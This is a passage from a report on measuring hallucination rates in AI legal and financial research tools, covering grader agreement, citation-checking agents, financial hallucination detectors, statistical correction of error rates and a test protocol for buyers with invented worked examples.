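Courts are also more likely to notice an invented case than a misleading description of a real one, because it is easy to prove that a case doesn't exist, while a misleading description may look like aggressive advocacy. Of 50 entries that Charlotin lists for November 2025, 39 include something fabricated, usually a case. In the Colombian experiment, nearly all the bad citations were to real laws. The tools and tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but detection probably explains part of the difference.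 If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, the number of recorded incidents will fall faster than the number of errors.

### What a single incident can prove

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of error occurs in real use and gets past review. If Howe's account is accurate, *Farris* shows that a draft from a specialist legal product can contain invented quotations and misstated cases that survive six hours of a lawyer's work. A vendor can still reply that the error is rare or that it has since fixed the product. Review can also fail at the court. Bloomberg Government reports that a senator criticised two judges for publishing faulty rulings after AI hallucinations.

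The absence of public incidents is much weaker evidence than their presence. A product may have none because it is accurate, because few people use it, because its users check everything, or because its errors are hard to notice.

### Errors in financial work

Court databases can't show how common AI hallucinations are in finance, because they include an investment memo or research note only if someone submits it to a court and the court discusses the hallucination.

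Errors in financial work would stay private for several likely reasons, though these are inferences. Colleagues are usually the first to read an internal memo, and they can correct it without telling anyone. A firm that finds an error in a client's report has a commercial reason to fix it quietly. Unlike a lawsuit, financial work usually has no opponent checking every source for mistakes.

A wrong figure can also pass for an ordinary human mistake. A colleague who found the mistake in the packaging company example would probably assume the analyst had read the wrong column, and might never ask about AI. An invented source in a published report is much more likely to attract attention, so public incidents in finance would tend to involve invented sources even if wrong periods and wrong companies were more common errors.

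## Who grades the answers, and how grading errors change the rate

Every hallucination rate depends on a grader, the person or program that decides which answers are wrong. Graders make mistakes, and when a tool rarely hallucinates, the correct answers they mark wrong can easily outnumber the tool's real errors.

### Grading one cited claim

Liu and colleagues built a test set for programs that check citations, and one item from it shows what the work involves. They took a passage from a real appeal brief about the US Parole Commission and changed two details. The altered passage claims that people can sue the commission's members under section 1983, a civil rights law, when the members act under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It cites page 1224 of *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223. A grader would go through these steps:

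1. Find the source, by looking up page 1223 in volume 370 of the Federal Reporter's third series.
2. Check that a case exists there and that its name matches. Both are fine here.
3. Find the passage. It isn't on page 1224, because Liu and colleagues moved the pincite to an earlier page.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim. It doesn't, since the original brief referred to the D.C. Revitalization Act and not to the Eighth Amendment.
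5. Check that the source is still valid. The court later vacated this judgment on other grounds, so the grader has to decide whether that matters for this point.

A grader who stopped after the second step would pass the citation.

The steps for a company filing are similar. The grader finds the filing, checks the company and year, finds the table cell, compares its row, column and unit with the claim, and looks for a later filing that restates the figure. The packaging company's revenue of $260 million would fail only the last check.

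Programs do the lookups, name comparisons, quotation searches and arithmetic well. They are weaker at judging whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. A citator's flag only partly settles whether a source is still valid, as the *Reynolds* answer showed.

### How often people agree

Magesh and colleagues graded by hand partly because they thought language models could not reliably distinguish a court's actual decision from its passing remarks. Three people shared the grading, with one person grading each response. A fourth person then regraded 48 of the responses using only the written criteria, without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels matched on 41 of the 48 responses (85.4%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

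Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%, which is plausible with three labels (accurate, incomplete and hallucinated).

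Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If two graders each flag a random 5% of answers, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.

A kappa of 0.77 is good for work this difficult, but the sample was only 48 responses, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 73% to 93%. The two graders' hallucination rates for these responses would differ by 15 points if the same grader marked a hallucination in all seven disagreements, and would be the same if the disagreements cancelled out. Magesh and colleagues later rechecked every hallucination label, which changed the results little. The accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI, for example, went from 19% to 20%.

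### What honest disagreement does to a rate

Suppose two lawyers grade the same 200 answers:

| | Second lawyer: hallucination | Second lawyer: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: hallucination | 24 | 6 |
| First lawyer: no hallucination | 10 | 160 |

Two lawyers grade the same answers and agree on 92% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. The first lawyer finds a hallucination rate of 15% and the second finds 17%. The rate is 12% if an answer counts as a hallucination only when both lawyers flag it, and 20% if one flag is enough.

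More careful reading would settle some of these disagreements, but not all. Two good lawyers can disagree about whether a case still supports a point after a later court has narrowed it. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness may be a matter of degree.

When two graders disagree, a third can break the tie, which produces a single rate but hides how many answers were contested. Dropping contested questions, as Thomson Reuters sometimes does, makes the graders look more consistent but probably removes some of the questions on which lawyers most need help. Liu and colleagues found a sensible compromise for ambiguous items, such as whether "fact checking" misquotes "factchecking". They credit a checker for flagging such an item but don't penalize it for passing one. For a hallucination rate, the equivalent is to publish the range, which is 12% to 20% in this example.

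Graders also disagree about financial answers. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared three finance experts' judgments with GPT-4o's on 200 answers and found that they matched about 94% of the time. Of the 12 disagreements, five concerned hedged wording in risk disclosures, four concerned restated figures, and three concerned time periods the text didn't state.

### Programs that check legal citations

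The test set by Liu and colleagues has 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 are statements that language models wrote about what a case decided. The researchers checked these 300 in Westlaw and found 42 correct. They ran the checkers on 390 of the excerpts.

GPT-5 worked as an agent that could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations in CourtListener, search the opinions and search the web. It caught 84.4% of the errors with these tools and 58.2% without them. This share is called recall, or sensitivity.

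Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (R) and precision (P), the share of flags that point to real errors. Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 41%.

About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught fewer errors (62.8%) when it ran on the Opus 4.8 model, but 76.1% of its flags were right.

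A lawyer checking a brief before filing might prefer GPT-5, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could lead to a fine. The accuracy of a measured error rate depends instead on the number of flags per real error, which is recall divided by precision. GPT-5 raised about 2.1 flags per real error and Claude Code about 0.8, so on this test, counting GPT-5's flags would give about twice the true error rate, and counting Claude Code's would understate it by about a sixth. Claude Code's count is closer because its misses and false alarms partly cancel, but they would not cancel in the same way in documents with fewer errors.

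Recall also varied widely by type of error:

| Inserted error | Approximate number in test | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched case name | 57 | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pincite | 53 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 42 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
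| Misrepresented content | 131 | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The numbers in the second column are inferred from the percentages. Claude Code's 3.6% has an implausible margin of error in the paper (plus or minus 14 points), but Claude Code's overall recall is consistent with a figure about that low.

GPT-5 got a perfect score on non-existent citations, but with only 31 items, its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. These citations were also easier to detect than the ones an AI tool is likely to invent. Liu and colleagues made them by inventing a series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", and adding random numbers, whereas an AI tool is more likely to invent a case in a series that exists.

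Pincites were hard to check, largely because of paywalls. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Paywalls also caused false alarms. Of the 132 sound citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them through other sources, sometimes by finding an opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

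A grader without a subscription to a commercial database needs a "could not check" label, or missing sources will inflate the error rate. CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law, so a grader can't complete the last grading step with it alone. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search, according to Liu and colleagues. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own such databases, so they can check their tools' citations more thoroughly and cheaply than outsiders.

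Some of GPT-5's other problems look fixable. About 37% of its misses happened because it ran out of steps, and another 31% because it stopped early, used the wrong output format or made similar mistakes. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a current model with more steps would probably do better. But the excerpts typically had only two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

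The answer key also had mistakes. Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, found more than ten typos in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and corrected the key. They reviewed only three of the five error types, so some apparent false alarms in the other two may also be real errors.

### Programs that check financial answers

PHANTOM, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether programs can detect hallucinated answers about SEC filings. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a language model wrote both a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question, and experts checked a subset. The detector receives an answer with up to 30,000 tokens of filing text, and the evidence may be at the beginning, middle or end. In tests by PHANTOM's creators, detectors did worse as the text got longer.

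Chen and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers in this design were longer, averaging 76.5 words compared with 35.0 for the faithful ones. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program that flags every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations, pass at least half of the faithful answers and be at least 75% accurate without reading the filing.

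PHANTOM also has little variety, since its creators classed 81.3% of its hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source. Chen and colleagues therefore built a test with nine types. They had a model write hallucinated answers of each type, and a separate check confirmed that 3,654 of about 4,085 answers were hallucinated. Only 66% of the attempts succeeded for the type modelled on PHANTOM's hallucinations. Without the check, the failed attempts would have counted as hallucinations that the detector missed.

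An ordinary detector missed 5.3% of the false statements about regulations, 6.8% of the wrong numbers and 11.1% of the wrong periods. It missed 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the PHANTOM-style hallucinations. It was generally better at catching small edits than answers that strayed far from the truth. Chen and colleagues found that the length of the filing text made no difference, whereas PHANTOM found that it did.

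This detector was 80.2% accurate overall. Flagging every answer would have been 89% accurate, because 89% of the answers were hallucinated, but it would have been useless. The miss rates imply that the detector caught about 78% of the hallucinations (its sensitivity) and passed about 97% of the sound answers (its specificity). These figures are rough because the paper is inconsistent about some types of error. For example, the detector misses 11.1% of wrong periods in one place and is 100% accurate on them in another. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity instead of accuracy, because a high accuracy score can come from a useless detector.

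Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions and raised its accuracy to 95.6%. The new version also receives the correct answer, so it could help grade a test that has an answer key but couldn't check a live product's answers to new questions. The researchers wrote the new instructions after studying errors on the same set of answers, so accuracy on a fresh set could be lower.

FinGround works more like the grading steps above. It splits an answer into claims, sorts them into six types and checks each type differently. It compares a reported figure with the table cell for the same company, period and unit. For a calculated figure, it identifies the formula, fetches the inputs and repeats the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5%. It would probably catch the error in which a tool reported the toolmaker's growth as 7.8% instead of 8.5%. When two filings give different figures,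 it uses the more recent filing and alerts the user.

Guo and colleagues tested FinGround, a hallucination detector, on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Finance experts had labeled each claim in those answers. FinGround caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of its flags were correct. Hedged words such as "approximately" caused about half of its false alarms, and restated figures caused almost a third.

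Recall fell to 71.4% on 50 wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value. This is a serious weakness because figures from adjacent periods are often that close. The packaging company's quarterly revenue was $250 million one year and $260 million the next, a difference of 4%. A stricter rule caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

In a four-week trial at a financial firm, 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions and reported 27 hallucinations that FinGround had missed. More than half involved calculated figures. Since the analysts could report only the misses they noticed, the real number was probably higher.

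### Inserted errors and natural ones

Most of these tests use errors that researchers inserted on purpose, so the researchers know where each error is and can make as many of each type as they need. But a grader may catch inserted errors at a different rate than the errors a product really makes.

Agand (2026) argues in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* that language models asked to invent errors produce ones that are too obvious. A real financial tool is more likely to take a figure from the next column than to make up a corporate acquisition. Agand therefore uses a program to imitate realistic mistakes. It can replace a figure with the one in a neighbouring cell, which in the packaging company's statement would turn operating income of $39 million into the previous year's $35 million. It can also put a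 wrong input into a calculation and recompute the result, which gives a wrong answer with correct arithmetic.

These errors are more realistic, but the program still sets how common each type is. An inserted number can also be correct by chance, so Agand has another model check the altered answers.

FinGround's main test avoids this problem because GPT models made the errors on their own. The most relevant errors for a buyer are those in the tested product's answers.

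### Correcting the rate

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct items that it passes. The rate it reports includes the errors it catches and its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

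Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Here is what happens when a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool hallucinates in 20 of 1,000 answers, a true rate of 2%, and the grader catches 90% of hallucinations and correctly passes 95% of the other answers. The grader would flag 67 answers, 49 of them (73%) wrongly, so the measured rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Correcting for the grader's error rates recovers the true rate: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%.

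The same grader would report almost exactly the right error rate for a tool that gets a third of its claims wrong, because the grader's misses and false alarms would cancel out. It would therefore make a good tool look much worse than it is, but not a bad one. It would also understate improvement: if a vendor halved its true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.9%.

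A buyer can't rely on a high precision score from a test with many errors, because precision falls when errors are rarer. In FinGround's test, the share of wrong claims ranged from 8% to 28% across the types that Guo and colleagues report. If the overall share was about a fifth, FinGround's specificity was about 98%. At that specificity, only about half of FinGround's flags would be right when checking a tool that gets 2% of its claims wrong, compared with 92.7% in the test.

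The corrected rate also depends heavily on the specificity estimate. With the same observed rate of 6.7%, a specificity of 96% instead of 95% gives a corrected rate of 3.1%, and 94% gives 0.8%. At 93%, the result is negative, so the inputs can't all be right. Sensitivity matters less when errors are rare. At 95% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% only changes the corrected rate from 2.0% to 2.3%.

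### Measuring the grader

To estimate the program's sensitivity and specificity, people can grade a random sample of the same claims by hand, without seeing the program's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of the errors they found that the program also flagged, and specificity is the share of the claims they approved that the program also passed.

Correcting the rate for the program's grading mistakes takes a lot of hand grading when errors are rare. If 2% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten wrong ones. If the program flags nine of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The interval for specificity would be about 93% to 97%, so the corrected rate could be from zero to about 4%. The 500 hand grades alone would give a narrower range, from 1.1% to 3.6%.

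Sampling the flagged and passed claims separately is often more efficient. Suppose the program flags 6.7% of 10,000 claims, and people check 200 of the flagged claims and find that 27% are real errors. The flagged claims then contribute 0.067 × 0.27, or about 1.8 percentage points, to the true error rate. People also have to check some passed claims for errors the program missed. Even if they find none in 300 passed claims, up to about 1% of all passed claims could still be wrong.

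These estimates apply only to the mix of errors in the sample. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation but only about half of the wrong pincites. If an update replaced all of a product's non-existent citations with an equal number of wrong pincites, GPT-5 would flag about half as many errors, even though the product made just as many as before. The hand grading therefore needs repeating after a major update.

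### When the grader and the product use the same model

A product and a grader built on the same language model may misread a passage in the same way. If the model tends to confuse six-month and three-month columns, the grader could approve the answers in which the product made that mistake.

Suppose two products each get 5% of their claims wrong, and an AI model grades both. It catches 90% of the errors from the product built on a different model, but only 60% from the product built on the same model as the grader. Even if the grader never marks a correct claim as wrong, the measured error rates would be 4.5% and 3.0%. Using a single sensitivity (the share of errors the grader catches) for both products would not correct this, so people need to estimate it for each product separately.

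There is little evidence on how large this effect is. Guo and colleagues found that FinGround's F1 score was three to four points lower on answers from Llama and Claude models than on answers from GPT-4o. Shared mistakes would produce the opposite result, because FinGround's detector was trained on GPT-4o's judgments. But training on GPT-written answers could have made it better at checking such answers, so the result doesn't settle the question. The drop was smallest for calculated figures, probably because repeating a calculation works the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

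Using a different model for grading reduces the risk. But a grader given only the passages the product retrieved can still miss errors caused by a bad search, so it should also search for sources itself.

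## A test that a buyer could run

A buyer can measure how often a current product is wrong on its questions by testing the product with questions from its own past work. None of the published rates estimates this for a particular buyer. A small test takes about 30 hours of grading, and a thorough one takes several hundred.

American lawyers also have a professional reason to test. Under Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association, a lawyer may check a tool's output less closely if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that the usual pilot hardly provides such a basis. A lawyer tries the tool on a handful of documents, finds the results acceptable and relies on it from then on, without recording or sharing the results.

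### The protocol

1. Fix the decision and the definition. "Which product should we buy?" and "Can analysts stop checking every figure?" need different tests. Write down what counts as a hallucination, what makes one serious, and which result would lead to which choice. The threshold depends on the task. As Williams notes, a rate of invented citations that is acceptable in an exploratory memo may not be acceptable in a brief for a court.

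2. Draw questions at random from past work. List the research requests of the last year or two and have a program pick from the list, because colleagues who are asked for test questions tend to remember the unusual ones. Take at most one question from each client matter, and remove names. NIST's *New Report*, from the American standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. A buyer wants the second figure, and random selection is what justifies estimating it from a sample.

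3. Add a set of hard questions and report it separately. For lawyers, these could involve overruled cases and false premises. For analysts, they could involve restated accounts and metrics that a company never published. When Martinon and colleagues tested the investment fund's assistant, 22 of their 121 questions were deliberately unsuitable, to see whether it would decline to answer. If a buyer mixes such questions into the main sample, the overall rate will depend on how many it happened to add.

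4. Keep the questions held out. The test itself sends them to the vendors, so set aside a second random batch that nobody enters into any product, and save it for a retest. NIST (2026) launched a programme in July that applies the same idea to AI models, testing them on data that stays sealed.

5. Write down the analysis before seeing any answers, including how to count refusals and contested items. Two products and a general model make three possible comparisons, and each is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. Name one main comparison in advance, or correct for all three. The free software library *evalci* (2026) makes this correction across every pair of models, including pairs that the user would rather not report. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, gives a single statistical model for comparing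 any number of systems on shared questions.

6. Run the competing products and a general model with web search on the same questions, in the same week, if the contracts allow it. The general model shows what the specialist subscription adds.

7. Repeat some questions in new conversations, since answers can vary. Researchers at Princeton University, who analysed more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, have urged NIST to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation in its own right.

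8. Record the date, the settings, the full answer with its links and, if the vendor discloses it, the version.

9. Grade blind. Vals AI removed links to proprietary sources, which would have revealed the product, and kept public links so that graders could follow them. Have a second person regrade a sample, and correct the rate for grading errors as the previous section describes. Check the answer key too. In Afane (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, a research tool seemed to make many errors when compared with a survey of American laws by government attorneys. Many of these "errors" were provisions that the attorneys had missed, and the tool's real accuracy was 92%. Recheck some items where the tool and the key agree as well, or the corrections will all favour the tool.

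10. Report hallucinations, refusals and severity separately, with confidence intervals. Report omissions too. A reader can't spot a missing authority from the answer alone, as Williams points out, so graders need a key that lists what a good answer must include.

### How many questions

Suppose a product gives 300 independent answers with no hallucination. The highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

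(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of answers. With 1,000 clean answers the limit is about 0.3%, and with 50 it is about 6%.

Telling two products apart takes more answers. If each product gets its own separate sample, the number of answers needed per product is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist (a two-sided test). For rates of 2% and 4%,

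n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

Few buyers can grade that many answers, but asking both products the same questions can reduce the number. With separate samples, one product may look worse only because it drew more of the difficult questions. With shared questions, both face the same difficulty, and only the questions on which exactly one of them hallucinates help to separate them. If *d* is the share of such questions, the formula becomes

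n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose the products' rates are 2% and 4%, and half of the better product's errors occur on questions that the other also gets wrong. Both then fail on 1% of questions, only the better one fails on another 1%, and only the worse one fails on 3%. So *d* is 4%, and the buyer needs about 780 questions instead of 1,140.

| True rates | Separate questions, answers per product | Same questions, half of the better product's errors shared |
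|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 780 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 310 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 150 |

Testing the products on the same questions doesn't reduce the number of questions needed if their failures are unrelated. Miller (2024) says in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this is uncommon, because even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark to detect a difference of three percentage points. A buyer with a few hundred questions can expect to detect only larger differences.

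### Errors that come in groups

These formulas assume independent answers, but the citations within one answer tend to be wrong together. If each answer has *m* citations, and the correlation between errors in the same answer is ρ, then *N* citations carry as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that one bad citation makes the others in the answer no more likely to be bad. A correlation of 1 means that the citations in an answer are either all good or all bad. Take 100 answers with 20 citations each and a correlation of 0.2. The 2,000 citations are worth 2,000 / 4.8, or about 417. A buyer who ignores this will publish a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Miller found an even larger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

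Grading fewer citations per answer, from more answers, makes the sample more informative. At the same correlation, 2,000 citations drawn four each from 500 answers give as much information as 1,250 independent ones. However, the buyer has to collect 500 answers and can't calculate an answer-level rate without grading each answer in full.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, three answers to each of 300 questions give an estimate only as precise as 450 answers to different questions would, though the buyer has to grade 900. Miller calculates that if questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and more repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds. So repeats are a good way to find out how erratic a product is, but a buyer with enough questions gets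 a better estimate of its error rate by asking new ones.

### A law firm compares two research tools

In this invented example, a firm with 150 lawyers wants to buy one of two research products, A or B. The firm names A versus B as the main comparison and includes a general model with web search for reference. It will count an error as serious if the error would have changed the advice to the client.

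The firm's library has a log of 4,000 past research requests. Of these, 60% are about a rule in one state, 30% are about how a rule applies to a set of facts, and 10% cover several states. The firm draws 100 questions at random from each type, because a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 on several states. It also writes 40 hard questions. Lawyers then grade the answers without knowing which product each came from.

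| Type of question | Share of the firm's requests | A: answers with a hallucination | B | Both A and B | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in one state | 60% | 3 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2 | 14 of 100 |
| Rule applied to facts | 30% | 8 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 5 | 20 of 100 |
| Several states | 10% | 30 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 9 | 25 of 100 |
| Simple total | | 13.7% | 12.7% | | 19.7% |
| Reweighted to the firm's requests | | 7.2% | 11.6% | | 16.9% |

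B looks slightly better in the simple total, but a third of the test questions cover several states, compared with a tenth of the firm's requests. To reweight the results, the firm multiplies each type's rate by its share of requests and adds the products. For A, that is

0.6 × 3% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.2%.

The same calculation gives 11.6% for B, so A is better for this firm by 4.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 8.5 points. If the firm had asked each product a different set of questions and got the same totals, the interval would have run from −0.5 to 9.3 points, and the firm couldn't have ruled out that the two were equally good.

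The firm can also reweight the results to see when its choice would change. If questions on several states grew to 30% of the firm's requests, with 45% about rules in one state and 25% about applying rules to facts, both products would have a rate of about 12%.

After reweighting, A refused to answer 7.5% of the questions, compared with 2.6% for B. Among the questions each product answered, the hallucination rates were 7.8% for A and 11.9% for B, so refusals explain little of A's advantage. Serious errors occurred in 2.7% of A's answers and 3.5% of B's, which is too close to tell the products apart. The results on the 40 hard questions were also too close, with A hallucinating on 11 and B on 9.

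The firm buys A because A did better on the measure chosen in advance. But the firm tells its lawyers not to use A for surveys of several states, where A was 16 points worse than B (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 25.5 points). Everyone still has to check citations, since about one answer in 14 has a hallucination.

The grading took most of the time:

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
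| Check and update the answer key | 340 questions | 15 | 85 |
| Grade one answer per question from each system | 1,020 answers | 20 | 340 |
| Regrade a fifth of them | 204 answers | 20 | 68 |
| Grade two repeats of 30 questions from each system | 180 answers | 20 | 60 |
| Run the questions, hide names, settle disagreements | | | 47 |
| Total | | | 600 |

The test costs $60,000 at an internal rate of $100 an hour. Leaving out the general model would save about a quarter of that. The price is reasonable for a firm about to spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on subscriptions, but excessive for one buying access for ten people.

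### An investment firm checks figures from filings

Another invented example is an investment firm whose analysts currently check every figure that a research tool takes from a company filing. The firm wants to know if spot checks would be enough. It decides in advance to allow them only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of figures that are wrong is below 1%.

The firm draws 150 past requests at random, each for ten figures, such as revenue and operating income for five quarters. It runs every request through both the tool and a general model with web search. Graders check each figure against the filings, using the steps in the previous section.

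The tool gets 24 of its 1,500 figures wrong, or 1.6%. All the errors come from five requests:

| Request | Wrong figures | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A company with a similar name |
| 2 | 5 | Six-month figures instead of quarterly ones |
| 3 | 5 | Six-month figures instead of quarterly ones |
| 4 | 3 | A later filing had restated the figures |
| 5 | 1 | Wrong unit |

The tool fails the firm's rule whether or not the firm accounts for the grouping of the figures. Wrongly treating the figures as independent gives an interval of 1.0% to 2.2%. Accounting for the grouping widens it to between about zero and 3.2%, and even that is rough because it depends on only five bad requests.

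The general model returned at least one wrong figure on 14 requests, and the tool also got three of those wrong. The general model alone failed on 11 requests, and the tool alone failed on two. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The firm therefore has good evidence that the tool is better than the general model, but not that it is good enough to use without full checking.

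The firm also ran 30 hard requests. Ten were for metrics that the companies had never reported, and the tool gave figures for four of those instead of indicating that it had found nothing.

A quicker check would be to look only at the company name and column headings of each table. This would take an analyst about a minute, compared with 20 minutes for checking ten figures, and would have caught 20 of the 24 errors. The remaining four are 0.3% of the figures. But the firm thought of this check after seeing what caused these errors, so it has to try it on new requests before relying on the 0.3% error rate.

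That second test needs to be larger, because a whole table can be wrong at once. Even if 150 requests produced no bad tables, 2% of tables could still be bad. Showing that fewer than 1% are bad would take about 300 requests without a bad table. The firm buys the tool, keeps full checking for now, and plans to test the heading check on 300 new requests.

The first test took 170 hours: 25 to find the filings, 100 to check 3,000 figures at two minutes each, 20 to regrade a fifth of them, and 25 for the hard requests. At $80 an hour, it cost $13,600. Checking figures is much cheaper than checking legal arguments, so financial firms have less excuse for buying without a test.

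### What 50 questions can show

A small firm can ask two products 50 questions each and grade the answers in about 33 hours, at 20 minutes per answer. Fifty questions per product are enough to find common faults. The firm has a 92% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects 5% of a product's answers, and a 64% chance if it affects 2%.

The test will give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Five hallucinations in 50 answers is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. Even with no hallucinations in 50 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, so a clean result would not justify checking the tool's answers less.

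This test can detect only a large difference between two products. If the products disagree on six questions and the same one is right every time, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but with only five such questions it is not (p = 0.06). A small firm that gets a less lopsided result can reasonably choose on price or ease of use, as long as neither product made the kind of error the firm most fears.

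Small firms could learn more by pooling their results. If ten firms each tested a product on 50 of their own questions, using the same definition and grading rules, they would have 500 answers for that product. Williams criticises private pilots partly because every organisation repeats the same work in its own way, so nobody can combine the results. The pooled rate would reflect the ten firms' combined mix of questions, but any firm could reweight the results to match its own mix.

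### Trials with users

Lawyers and analysts correct some of a tool's errors and miss others. Suppose one product hallucinates in 7% of answers and users catch 80% of the errors, while another hallucinates in 3% but users trust it more and catch only 40%. The first leaves errors in 1.4% of the finished work and the second in 1.8%. A buyer can test for this by having professionals do realistic assignments with and without the tool, then counting the errors in the work they hand in.

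*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with law students. It tested the 2024 version of Vincent AI, vLex's research assistant, and o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did six assignments, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, in random combinations.

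The work done with Vincent AI contained three hallucinations in total, and the work done with o1-preview contained 11, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students without AI produced about as many as those with Vincent AI, according to the abstract of an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. A buyer who tested only the tool would be comparing Vincent AI with a standard of zero errors, which the unaided students didn't meet either.

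Each condition had up to 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare in all of them. The difference between the tools could also be due to chance. If both were equally likely to cause hallucinations, 14 independent ones would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time.

Both tools improved the overall quality of work on four of the six assignments, and o1-preview improved it more. A firm that judged only by quality would have picked the tool with more hallucinations. Both tools are now out of date. Law students may also check less well than experienced lawyers, or more carefully because they know researchers are watching.

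A newer trial, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), counted mistakes of every kind. The researchers built an assistant for a Los Angeles court to help staff review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It checks whether the creditor's papers meet seven legal requirements and quotes the evidence. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it.

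Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. The published figures imply that unaided students got about 12% of their decisions wrong and assisted students about 6%, so the assistant removed nearly half of the errors.

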